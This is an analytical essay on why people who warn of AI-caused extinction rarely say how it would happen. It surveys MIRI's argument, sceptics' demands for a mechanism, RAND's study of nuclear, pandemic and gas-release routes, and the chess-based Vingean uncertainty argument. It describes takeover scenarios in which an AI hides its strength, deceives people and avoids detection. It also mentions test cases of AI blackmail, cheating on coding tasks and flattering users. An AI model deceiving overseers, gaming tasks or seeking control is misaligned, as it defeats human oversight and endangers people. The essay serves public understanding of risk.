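# "How exactly would AI kill everyone?": the refusal to give a specific answer and what it costs in credibility

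## What the question asks and why it keeps coming back

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the best-known: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three companies racing to build the technology.

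The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. The Center kept it short deliberately. Its preamble said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help them do so and let experts see how many others were worried. People who would disagree about everything beyond the sentence could also sign it. But comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war drew attention to the missing explanation, because everybody knows roughly how those kill people.

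Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, soon complained in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that the signatories had given no tangible scenario. He argued that anyone who labels AI an extinction risk ought to clarify how it could happen. A week after the statement, Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, published a public letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). Ng wrote that he really respected Hinton and Bengio, but "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He promised to ask people who might explain it. The only path to disaster he mentions is an AI launching nuclear weapons by itself, which he dismisses because no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing it. Listeners who aren't told how AI would kill everyone may well imagine their own explanation,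 possibly a bad one.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, did give some detail in an email to CBS MoneyWatch. He wrote of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", and his list included bioweapons made with the help of AI (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*). But naming a weapon doesn't explain who does what, in which order, why nobody stops it, or why it kills everyone when the worst plagues in history did not. The example also concerns people using AI, rather than an AI acting against people.

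Cristianini and Ng wanted to know by what physical means AI would kill everyone. A full answer would describe the mechanism step by step, from an AI system's actions to mass death.

### The argument behind the warning

MIRI's *The Problem* gives a stark version of the case for extinction. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that has spent two decades on technical research into the problem.) The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, which went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human in three days. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals directly. They train the system until its behaviour looks right, but they cannot reliably check what it is aiming at, so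 they may end up with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more raw material and nobody able to switch the system off. People use that energy and material, and they might switch the system off, so a superintelligence would not need to hate them to kill them. MIRI compares people in this position to the crabgrass on a construction site.

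MIRI describes three ways a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. It could take the resources that people live on, remove people as rivals because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals, or build machinery so fast that the waste heat and by-products make the Earth uninhabitable. These accounts are more physically concrete than critics usually grant, since people do die of heat and hunger. MIRI gives less detail about how a program in a data centre would come to control mines and factories. It offers an outline in which a mind that works thousands of times faster than ours would out-invent us, hide its strength and strike only when it was sure of winning. Beyond that, MIRI says, "Predicting the specifics of what an ASI would do seems impossible today" (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence).

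Many people who take the risk seriously accept only part of this. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in, but most of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement have not committed to any such figure.

### Four questions in one

"How would AI kill us?" sounds like one question. It runs at least four together:

1. Can anyone build an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work?
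2. Would it have goals that conflict with ours?
3. If it came to a conflict, would it win?
4. By what physical means would people die?

Writers on both sides can separate an AI's motive for killing everyone from its means when they have the space. MIRI argues under separate headings that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to wipe people out and that it would be able to. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, devoted an essay to motive, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), in which he asks why a machine indifferent to humanity would destroy it. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he listed "why would they kill us" and "how" as separate questions among about five that people start from. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* recounts how a team at RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, set aside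 whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

In conversation the questions are much harder to separate. Suppose a programmer tells her uncle at dinner that AI might end the human race. "How would it do that?" he asks. "Nobody knows how to give it goals we could live with," she says, "and we'd be in its way." He asked about means and she has given a motive, so he tries again: "But it's a program on a computer. How?" "It would be better at planning than all of us put together. We'd lose." She has told him who would win, but not how. "You still haven't said what it does," he says, and she suggests an engineered disease. "We'd have quarantines." "Then it would do something else." She thinks he has refused three answers, all of which he considers dodges. Neither is being dishonest. The uncle may really doubt that anyone can build such an AI at all, in which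 case even a flawless mechanism would not have persuaded him.

The question about means also involves a smaller confusion. Answering "How *would* it kill us?" requires forecasting which path events will take, out of the many that might lead to the same end, while answering "How *could* it kill us?" requires only an example to show that some path exists. The programmer could sensibly say that she has no forecast and then give an example. If she stops after admitting that she has no forecast, a listener who wanted an example will conclude that she has no example either.

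### Why people go on asking

People ask the question each time the warning reaches a new audience. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from October 2025, began with Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades and noted that there was "no consensus if and how that might happen". Three of the five experts it consulted answered no. In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It reported that experts worry people will turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it, and that a rogue system could then develop biological or chemical weapons, cripple infrastructure or concentrate power. This answer gave broad categories with little detail, much like the list that Hendrycks had emailed three years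 before.

People keep asking the question partly because the warning usually reaches them as a number. Reporters ask researchers for their p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios collected estimates of 99.99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 20 percent from Hinton, who added that anybody giving such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Listeners can learn from such a figure how worried the speaker is, but not what would happen, so they ask. People also mean different things by "doom". Axios noted that some mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Someone who has loss of control in mind doesn't need a mechanism for killing eight billion people and may never have thought about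 one, so they may have no answer when an interviewer asks for it.

Progress in AI has probably made the question more pressing too. Sceptics can rely less than they could in 2023 on doubting that anyone will ever build superintelligence, so more of their case has to rest on what it could do once it existed. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who is sceptical of the extinction argument, discussed the question in September 2026 in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. He thought superintelligence was perhaps still some distance away, but he conceded that AI had recently solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics and that this might leave his readers "feeling less optimistic".

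### The answers on offer

People who warn of extinction have given four kinds of answer to the "how" question.

- **The path cannot be predicted:** a superintelligence would find a way to win that people are not clever enough to foresee, so that one can be sure of the outcome and ignorant of the route.
- **The details are dangerous:** a good answer would be an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information, because somebody might use it.
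- **Here is a harmless example:** the speaker describes a path that no attacker could follow, to show that some path exists.
- **Here is a full scenario:** the speaker follows one path in detail as a narrative, usually with dates and actors, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares do in what The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the "sci-fi parable" in the middle of their book.

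Many speakers combine these reasons for not answering, though the reasons can seem to conflict. A speaker who says that humans can't foresee how AI would kill everyone will have trouble also claiming that the details are too dangerous to publish. Both can be true if the speaker knows of some ways it could happen and expects a superintelligence to find better ones, but speakers often don't explain this.

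The four replies also address different questions. The reply that nobody can predict the path is mainly a claim about who would win. Walsh calls it an "annoying catch-22" because only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, so the person who asks can never get an answer. A scenario does describe the means, but only for one path, and a critic can attack that path without addressing the rest of the argument.

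### Two costs

A speaker who warns that AI could kill everyone but declines to say how may give listeners less reason to believe the warning, and may also make them believe it less. People who argue about vagueness constantly confuse these two effects, though either can occur without the other.

Suppose a locksmith tells a shopkeeper that a burglar could get through her back door, but he won't show her how. If he knows locks, his word is decent evidence, and she has reason to replace hers. She may still ignore him because his refusal sounds like a bluff, even though it doesn't weaken the evidence much. The next day, a salesman who knows nothing about locks describes the burglary minute by minute. She believes him and buys a new door, although the detail in his story gives her no good reason to believe it.

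How much credibility people lose by not saying exactly how AI would kill everyone depends heavily on why the detail is missing. Suppose a locksmith tells a shopkeeper that her lock can be opened but doesn't say how. If he has a method and is withholding it, he could show it to the police or her insurer, who could then vouch for him. If he only feels sure that some method must exist, he has nothing to show anyone. He sounds the same to the shopkeeper in either case, so she has to work out which is true.

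Walsh's treatment of the unpredictable path shows both costs. He calls the answer annoying, which describes its effect on a listener. He also orders his five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and argues that this order runs from least to most probable, which is a claim about what there is reason to believe. Ng's letter mostly describes his own reaction, which was that he could not see how extinction would happen and was not persuaded. Whether he should have given more weight to the judgment of colleagues he respected is a separate question, but he seems to have taken that question seriously, since he wrote of an "ethical responsibility to keep an open mind".

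How much the refusal to give a specific answer should lower our confidence in the warning depends on how specific the warners could be expected to be if they were right. How much it actually weakens the warning's appeal has to be measured with polls and experiments on real audiences, and the results can surprise people who are sure that vagueness puts the public off. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll came before the one-sentence statement, when there was no agreed mechanism. It cannot show whether a mechanism would have raised the figure, or whether the 61 percent were right.

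## The sceptics' case: a claim of extinction needs a mechanism

Sceptics give at least four reasons for asking for a mechanism, often several at once. Some say that anyone who predicts an unprecedented event should explain how it would happen. Some say that nobody can check a story that would fit any observation. Others think that killing every human is physically much harder than the warners suppose, or that without a mechanism nobody knows what to guard. These reasons can conflict. For instance, if a physicist shows that a plan for killing everyone would fail, then the claim can be tested after all, which contradicts the second reason.

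### Who owes the explanation

In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the YouTuber daveshap calls the prediction that AI will probably kill everyone "an extraordinary claim with a dearth of evidence". This criticism comes from someone who has heard the arguments, as daveshap joined the AI safety movement a couple of years before ChatGPT appeared.

Sceptics often add that humanity has survived plagues, ice ages and two world wars, so an estimate of extinction risk based on past cases has to start at zero. They argue that anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why. But this record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if humanity had died out, no one would be alive to observe it.

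A commenter on the political writer Richard Hanania's website answered the point about history with an analogy. Astronomers see an alien starship, a hundred miles long, heading for Earth. Nobody knows what the aliens want or what weapons they carry, and there is no record of earlier starships to consult. It would still be foolish to conclude that the ship is harmless, so people can have good reason to worry without knowing a mechanism. But the astronomers have seen the ship, while many sceptics doubt that a hostile superintelligence is coming at all, and the analogy doesn't address that doubt. Ignorance about the aliens also doesn't justify near certainty that they will kill everyone.

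People who warn of extinction sometimes argue that it is nearly certain because a superintelligence would have so many ways to kill us that one is bound to work. Participants in the discussion on Hanania's site also pointed out that these ways aren't independent. If they all require an AI that wants people gone and can hide its preparations, and there is a 5 percent chance of anyone building such an AI, then even a thousand ways can't raise the total chance above 5 percent.

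A more careful defence of the sceptics' demand comes from an online discussion among people who mostly take AI risk seriously. One of them wanted an explanation of how an AI would win that went beyond saying it would be clever enough to win automatically. Another asked in reply whether an AI could take over the world by being as persuasive as history's most able politicians and holding a million times as many conversations.

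A participant then described a scenario in which scientists revive Neanderthals, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than us, and settle them in our towns until there are enough of them to beat the rest of humanity in a war. The Neanderthals might well have different values from ours, but the participant would still doubt that they were going to wipe us out, because they probably wouldn't want to. The participant would also think it natural to ask anyone who predicted extinction for a specific account of how it would happen.

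This comparison assumes that the other side would win, which is what the warners usually work hardest to prove. But even if it could kill everyone, it might not. One person objected that the claim under discussion had been about taking over the world, and added that takeover seemed reasonably likely but extinction unlikely even after a takeover. That concedes a lot to the sceptics about extinction.

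A better answer is that a machine, unlike Neanderthals, wouldn't need the same air, food and climate as we do, so it could ruin all three for us without hurting itself. MIRI's waste-heat account works roughly like this. But anyone who gives this answer has started to describe a mechanism, and the Neanderthal comparison was meant to show that they should.

How much people should explain also depends on how much they claim. MIRI's research leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90 percent, need to explain far more than a researcher who says a 5 percent chance is too high to ignore. A sceptic who puts the chance at practically zero is also making a confident claim and needs to give reasons for it.

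### What would count against the claim

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and wrote the essay in reply to critics who say their company's work will destroy the world. The essay targets *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and the MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky, because the book comes closer than anything else to a standard version of the critics' case.

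Some sceptics went through the chapter arguing that AIs will end up with alien goals. They found a dialogue of about 800 words between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI company, and almost no research on real systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that also makes predictions about the weaker AIs that people can study now. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

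Yudkowsky and Soares do list evidence in an online appendix, including an AI that blackmailed someone in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users after an update. They think this is what one would expect of machines with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's good behaviour proves little, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Nobody takes that suspicion seriously without some specific sign of murderous intent.

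Nearly all of this concerns what an AI would want rather than how people would die, but the complaint also applies to the missing mechanism. If someone proposes a mechanism, other people can check its steps. For example, if it requires robots that can run power stations unattended, an engineer can find out each year how close such robots are. If the claim is only that a superintelligence would find some way, no discovery about disease, robots or supply chains can count against it, because whenever a critic rules out one path, the person making the claim can point to another.

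One commenter on the essay defended the book by saying that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical. There are reasons to expect that the worrying behaviour won't appear, or will be easy to correct, until AIs are very capable. And when researchers provoke it in an experiment, people tend to dismiss the experiment as artificial. I think the first point is stronger. An AI that can't yet win a conflict has little reason to start one, just as a bank employee who plans a robbery has good reason to be honest with the petty cash. Both sides should therefore expect to see years of good behaviour, which is frustrating but doesn't make the warning false.

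Barnett and colleagues answer this too. They expect AIs to pass through a middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances and fail in others, rather than jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody could easily switch it off, and it couldn't easily take over the world. While AIs are in this range, they argue, people will see the problems and correct them. OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed what went wrong and patched it.

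If a moderately powerful AI would reveal its intentions, the warning can be tested before the catastrophe. If it would hide them until it was sure of winning, as MIRI expects, we will learn much less from the middle period than Barnett and colleagues hope.

Their two criticisms are also in some tension. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say that it "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. If so, the theory made a prediction that has done badly. They seem to object mainly that Yudkowsky and Soares won't count such results against themselves. That may be a fair criticism of the two men, but other people can still judge the theory by its predictions.

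### How hard it would be

Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, is willing to grant the existence of machines that outdo the best humans. He is a physicist who also writes science fiction, and he has always assumed that such machines were possible. What bothers him is the proportions of the stories. Their authors spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of misaligned superintelligence, he says, and then "wrap up the omnicide part in two or three vague paragraphs". (Omnicide means the killing of everyone.)

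Kaveh thinks these authors see their job as proving that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned, and that they then assume it would have thousands of reasons to kill people and thousands of easy ways to do it. He suspects them of treating the physical world like a hackable computer, though nobody can copy a steelworks overnight the way an intruder can copy a program onto a million machines.

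Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligence kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. He objects that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that an AI could hardly prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing. He also rejects the popular comparison with chess, in which a stronger player reliably wins with moves nobody can predict.

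These objections are good ones against a predicted date for extinction but weaker against the prediction that it will happen at all, and Kaveh's title covers both. If building the factories takes forty years instead of four, people have more time to notice and respond. That matters a great deal, but the delay alone doesn't save them. Kaveh says he isn't arguing against understanding AI better before developing it much further.

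A short account of how AI would kill everyone can still be correct. In a September 2026 post, the software engineer Sean Goedecke asks "Okay, but how?" and answers that AI researchers have made concrete suggestions over the past two decades. He ranks them by plausibility, with an engineered disease first. Kaveh argues that few of the people who make such suggestions have worked out the logistics.

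This dispute stems from a disagreement about the word "intelligence". Many AI researchers define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a superintelligence can do more or less anything that physics allows, because an AI that couldn't get hold of trucks, factories and helpers wouldn't qualify. Sceptics usually mean something closer to skill at thinking, which even a prisoner with little power to act can have in abundance.

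Sceptics often say, correctly, that superintelligence isn't omnipotence. But this is reassuring only if killing everyone would require near-omnipotence, and many people who warn of extinction believe much less would be enough. Somebody has to go through the possible routes one at a time to find out how much it would take.

### The RAND study

Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, proposed a study of how an AI could cause human extinction and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. By his account, the three of them "swallowed our AI skepticism" and tried to work out how it could actually happen. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, came out in May 2025, as did Vermeer's article about it for the public in Scientific American.

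They set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single good scenario would refute the hypothesis.

They asked how an AI might exploit each of three dangers that people already regard as threats to the species: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not count the collapse of civilisation, or even the death of nearly everyone, as extinction.

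The RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the nuclear systems without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction.

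Vermeer argued in Scientific American that if an AI fired every nuclear warhead in the world, the result would be cataclysmic but some people would survive. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. The explosions couldn't reach everybody, the fires would put up less ash than the meteor that probably killed off the dinosaurs did, and the fallout couldn't cover all the world's farmland.

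A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that a deliberately engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle was reaching everyone, since some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they saw what was happening.

An AI would have to keep hunting for survivors after most of the people who maintain its power supply and data centres had died. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

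**Geoengineering.** Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that secretly making and releasing enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", yet they also wrote that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Sceptics usually complain about roughly the opposite gap, that nobody has explained how an AI would kill everyone.

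The team decided that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or weapons;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. He also thinks it plausible that people will build an AI with all four, possibly without meaning to. In Scientific American, he notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen AIs that can scheme and deceive. This list is probably the most useful part of the study for anyone who wants a testable warning, because researchers can measure progress towards at least three of the four.

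The team left several other possibilities open. An attacker might combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody. A small group of survivors might die in a later natural disaster that a larger population would have withstood.

Vermeer's article differs from the report more in emphasis than in substance, but that matters because far more people will have read the article. He tells readers that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility", and doesn't mention that the geoengineering route might have falsified the team's hypothesis.

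Vermeer's article is, surprisingly, more alarming than the report about pandemics, which it calls a plausible extinction threat. The report says the team couldn't determine how likely that outcome was. Vermeer also argues in the article against shutting AI development down, because he considers its benefits too valuable to give up for a "highly uncertain catastrophe". The work on warheads and gases can't settle whether those benefits outweigh the risk.

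The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to human survival, noticed the same difference in tone. Its *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) points out that the report treats two of the three nuclear possibilities as serious risks, and declines to call them existential only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. The Observatory found that "hardly comforting".

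Their more basic objection to the method was that an AI would have no reason to limit itself to three routes that three people at RAND had thought of, or to try to kill everyone at once, which conquerors seldom do. When German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, a country of nine million surrendered, so the attackers had to kill only about one person in 8,000. An AI could likewise take control first and then, if it wanted people dead, kill them by any means and at any speed. The isolated communities whose survival prevented extinction in RAND's calculations would have no one to protect them.

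This is the best reply to the argument from physical difficulty, but it didn't satisfy every reader of the post. One wrote that the Observatory "could have done with a concrete example", since even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. The reader had a point. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam, and the Dutch knew whom they were surrendering to. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate the media, or steal money and hire people, but it doesn't explain how either would give the AI control of the world. The missing mechanism is now how an AI would take over, rather than how it would kill everyone. That may be easier to explain, because people have taken over countries many times but have never exterminated the species.

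RAND's results also bear less directly on MIRI's argument than they seem to. The team concluded that extinction by these three routes wouldn't be plausible unless somebody deliberately sought it. In MIRI's argument, the AI needn't seek extinction, because people die as a side effect of its other plans. RAND didn't examine an AI that builds too much, though a critic could fairly answer that MIRI hasn't examined one in as much detail as RAND gave its three routes.

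### What anyone could do about it

Because Vermeer's team had named specific routes to extinction, he could recommend ways to address them. He suggests cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, monitoring more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. All of these would be worth doing even if no AI ever turned against people. An official who hears only that a superintelligence would find a way to kill everyone can't draw up such a list.

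In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics blogger Noah Smith writes that people discussing superintelligence tend to wonder what will happen if it is so smart that it kills us all. He doesn't think these conversations are silly, and he knows of no law of the universe that rules out that outcome. But "I don't feel like I have a lot to add to that discussion," he writes. He compares it to ants five million years ago asking what humans might one day do to their anthills.

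Other sceptics imagine someone announcing a 10 percent chance that another planet will hit the Earth within a decade. They ask what anyone would do about it, even if everyone believed it.

Some people inside the AI safety community also complain that its dominant narrative leaves out "how exactly". They say its members discuss in great detail, with graphs, how AI might become superintelligent, but then lose interest in what happens next. Now and then somebody proposes a way for everyone to die, somebody else explains why it wouldn't work, and the objector is told they have missed the point, after which the same exchange repeats with another proposal.

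The people who complain about the refusal to give a specific answer aren't trying to dismiss the danger. They say that if the most likely ways to die are disease, starvation or missiles, those who fear extinction ought to find out which is easiest to cause and try to make it harder. Some paths may already be feasible, and others need watching because they may become feasible in a few years.

The type of path also affects who has to act. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in The Lancet that names the malicious use of AI as a threat to human survival this century, though an unlikely one. A government can try to keep dangerous tools away from malicious people, but that won't help much if the danger is an AI that its own makers can't control.

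A few researchers have tried to supply what is missing. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts and illustrates ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, which is close to what the critics wanted. It presents these as possibilities that people can work to avoid and doesn't claim that any is inevitable.

People who warn of extinction without a particular path in mind can still reply that if every path begins with somebody building a misaligned superintelligence, the thing to prevent is building it. A firm that catches its accountant forging signatures can take away his access without working out which account he would have emptied. Guarding the paths one by one might even be a mistake, if a superintelligence could use one that nobody had thought of.

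This reasoning is valid, and it is why MIRI asks governments to stop the development of superintelligence rather than to stockpile vaccines. But it makes the advice much harder to follow. Better pandemic surveillance costs relatively little and is worth the money if the next outbreak is natural. Halting the most advanced AI would mean giving up any benefits it would have brought, perhaps for decades, and persuading rival countries to do the same. A government would reasonably want to be much surer of the danger before doing that than before funding a few more laboratories. People who warn of extinction without naming a path are therefore asking for the most drastic measure without offering the kind of detail that sceptics say they need.

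## The reply that the outcome is predictable and the path is not

In a 2023 TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected AI to kill everyone. He compared this to playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He couldn't predict how anyone would lose to it, but he could predict that it would win. After the talk, the host asked him for one or two ways an AI might get out onto the internet and start commanding things in the physical world. Yudkowsky began by saying this was hard to answer because nobody can predict exactly where a better chess program will move.

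Yudkowsky has been making this argument since 2008. Unlike the other answers to the "how" question, it implies that more effort or candour wouldn't supply the missing mechanism. If he is right, nobody should expect to know the AI's plan, and anyone who claims to know it has probably underestimated the AI.

### Why nobody can predict a better player's moves

If you could predict which move the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov would make in any position, you could play as well as he does by making those moves yourself. Since you don't play that well, you can't predict all his moves.

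*Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on this reasoning, takes its name from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius but still has to come up with the genius's ideas.

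The point is close to a logical truth. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* considers an apparent way round it, which is to work through a chess computer's calculations by hand. Anyone who did so would know the computer's next move, but only by running the same program very slowly, and they would then be playing at its strength. The point fails in very simple games. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence couldn't play any better.

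People also sometimes take more from the chess analogy than it proves. Yudkowsky says he plays about two games of chess a year, yet he could predict a few things about Kasparov's play, such as that Kasparov wouldn't leave himself open to checkmate on the next turn. A beginner who has no idea how Kasparov would beat her can still show one way to lose in four moves, which proves that losing is possible. People who use the analogy can therefore decline to predict how an AI would kill everyone, but they should still give an example of how one could.

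### Why the winner can still be predictable

Being unable to predict a player's moves doesn't tell you that they will win, because a player who chose moves at random would be just as hard to predict.

*Vingean uncertainty* separates the two cases with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly the probabilities you wrote down. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines in any position, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the machine has probably found something you missed.

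You can expect Deep Blue to win without predicting its moves, because you know it picks them for their chance of leading to a win. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. That confidence depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the way around. He doesn't need to know the streets, or even which part of the city they started from.

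One reader objected that a pinball also bounces unpredictably before it falls into the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. Another pointed out that if you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. Neither example weakens the argument much, and the thermostat somewhat supports it, since nobody finds a thermostat mysterious. But we can explain why each outcome occurs. The pinball table slopes, and the thermostat corrects any drift. Anyone who predicts an outcome without a path still needs to explain why things would end up there.

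### What the Elo formula shows

Chess players have an explanation, and they can put a number on it. The Elo system gives each player a rating that rises and falls with their results. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For a gap of 800 it is 0.01, which gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

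| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Another essay, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, puts Stockfish at 3700. Given that 818-point gap, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Ordinary players would do far worse. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish 14, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 2,450 points.

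The formula uses no information about moves. Two experts could agree that Stockfish would score 99 out of 100 against Carlsen while disagreeing about every move in all hundred games. Yudkowsky is right that in chess people can know the outcome without knowing the path.

But d can only be calculated from a long record of finished games, all played from the same starting position, under the same rules, between people who were trying to win. No such record exists for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, so nobody has a d to put into the formula. Yudkowsky and Soares have other reasons for thinking the gap would be enormous, such as how fast a machine could think. The forecast has to rest entirely on those reasons, because chess ratings only measure gaps between chess players.

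The two men don't claim to be certain. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement, they write that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". But they also call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, and a chess player would want to see many games before making such a confident forecast. *Belief in Intelligence* stresses that a belief in Kasparov's superiority is testable because it predicts that he will win. People can check that prediction every time he plays, but they could check the one about superintelligence only once, and nobody would be alive afterward if it were correct.

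The cases also differ in whether the predicted outcome is the goal. Kasparov's opponent predicts that Kasparov will win, which is what Kasparov wants. The AI in MIRI's argument kills people only on the way to some other goal, so human extinction, on MIRI's account, is more like passing the cathedral on Yudkowsky's drive than reaching the airport. Yudkowsky can be sure of reaching the airport, but he can't be sure of passing the cathedral, because that depends on the route.

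MIRI would answer that nearly every path an AI could take to its goal includes everyone's death, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with the energy and material that people live on. That may well be true. *Vingean uncertainty* gives a good example of how one can know such a thing. Someone who found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it was moving power around, without any idea what the aliens wanted. But once Yudkowsky relies on this argument, he is predicting part of the path as well as the outcome, and a sceptic can fairly ask for more detail about that part.

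### Whether the world is enough like chess

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts much of their argument. The reviewer expects AI to progress quickly over the next decade and agrees that nobody can train an AI to follow human values predictably. The reviewer thinks the weakest part of the argument is the claim that a superintelligence would become powerful enough to kill everyone, and that chess is a poor model for judging that claim.

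Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals have neither advantage, which is why soldiers say that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Scientists are in a similar position. Clever scientists think of better experiments, but the results still surprise them, so the time and money that experiments take often slow progress.

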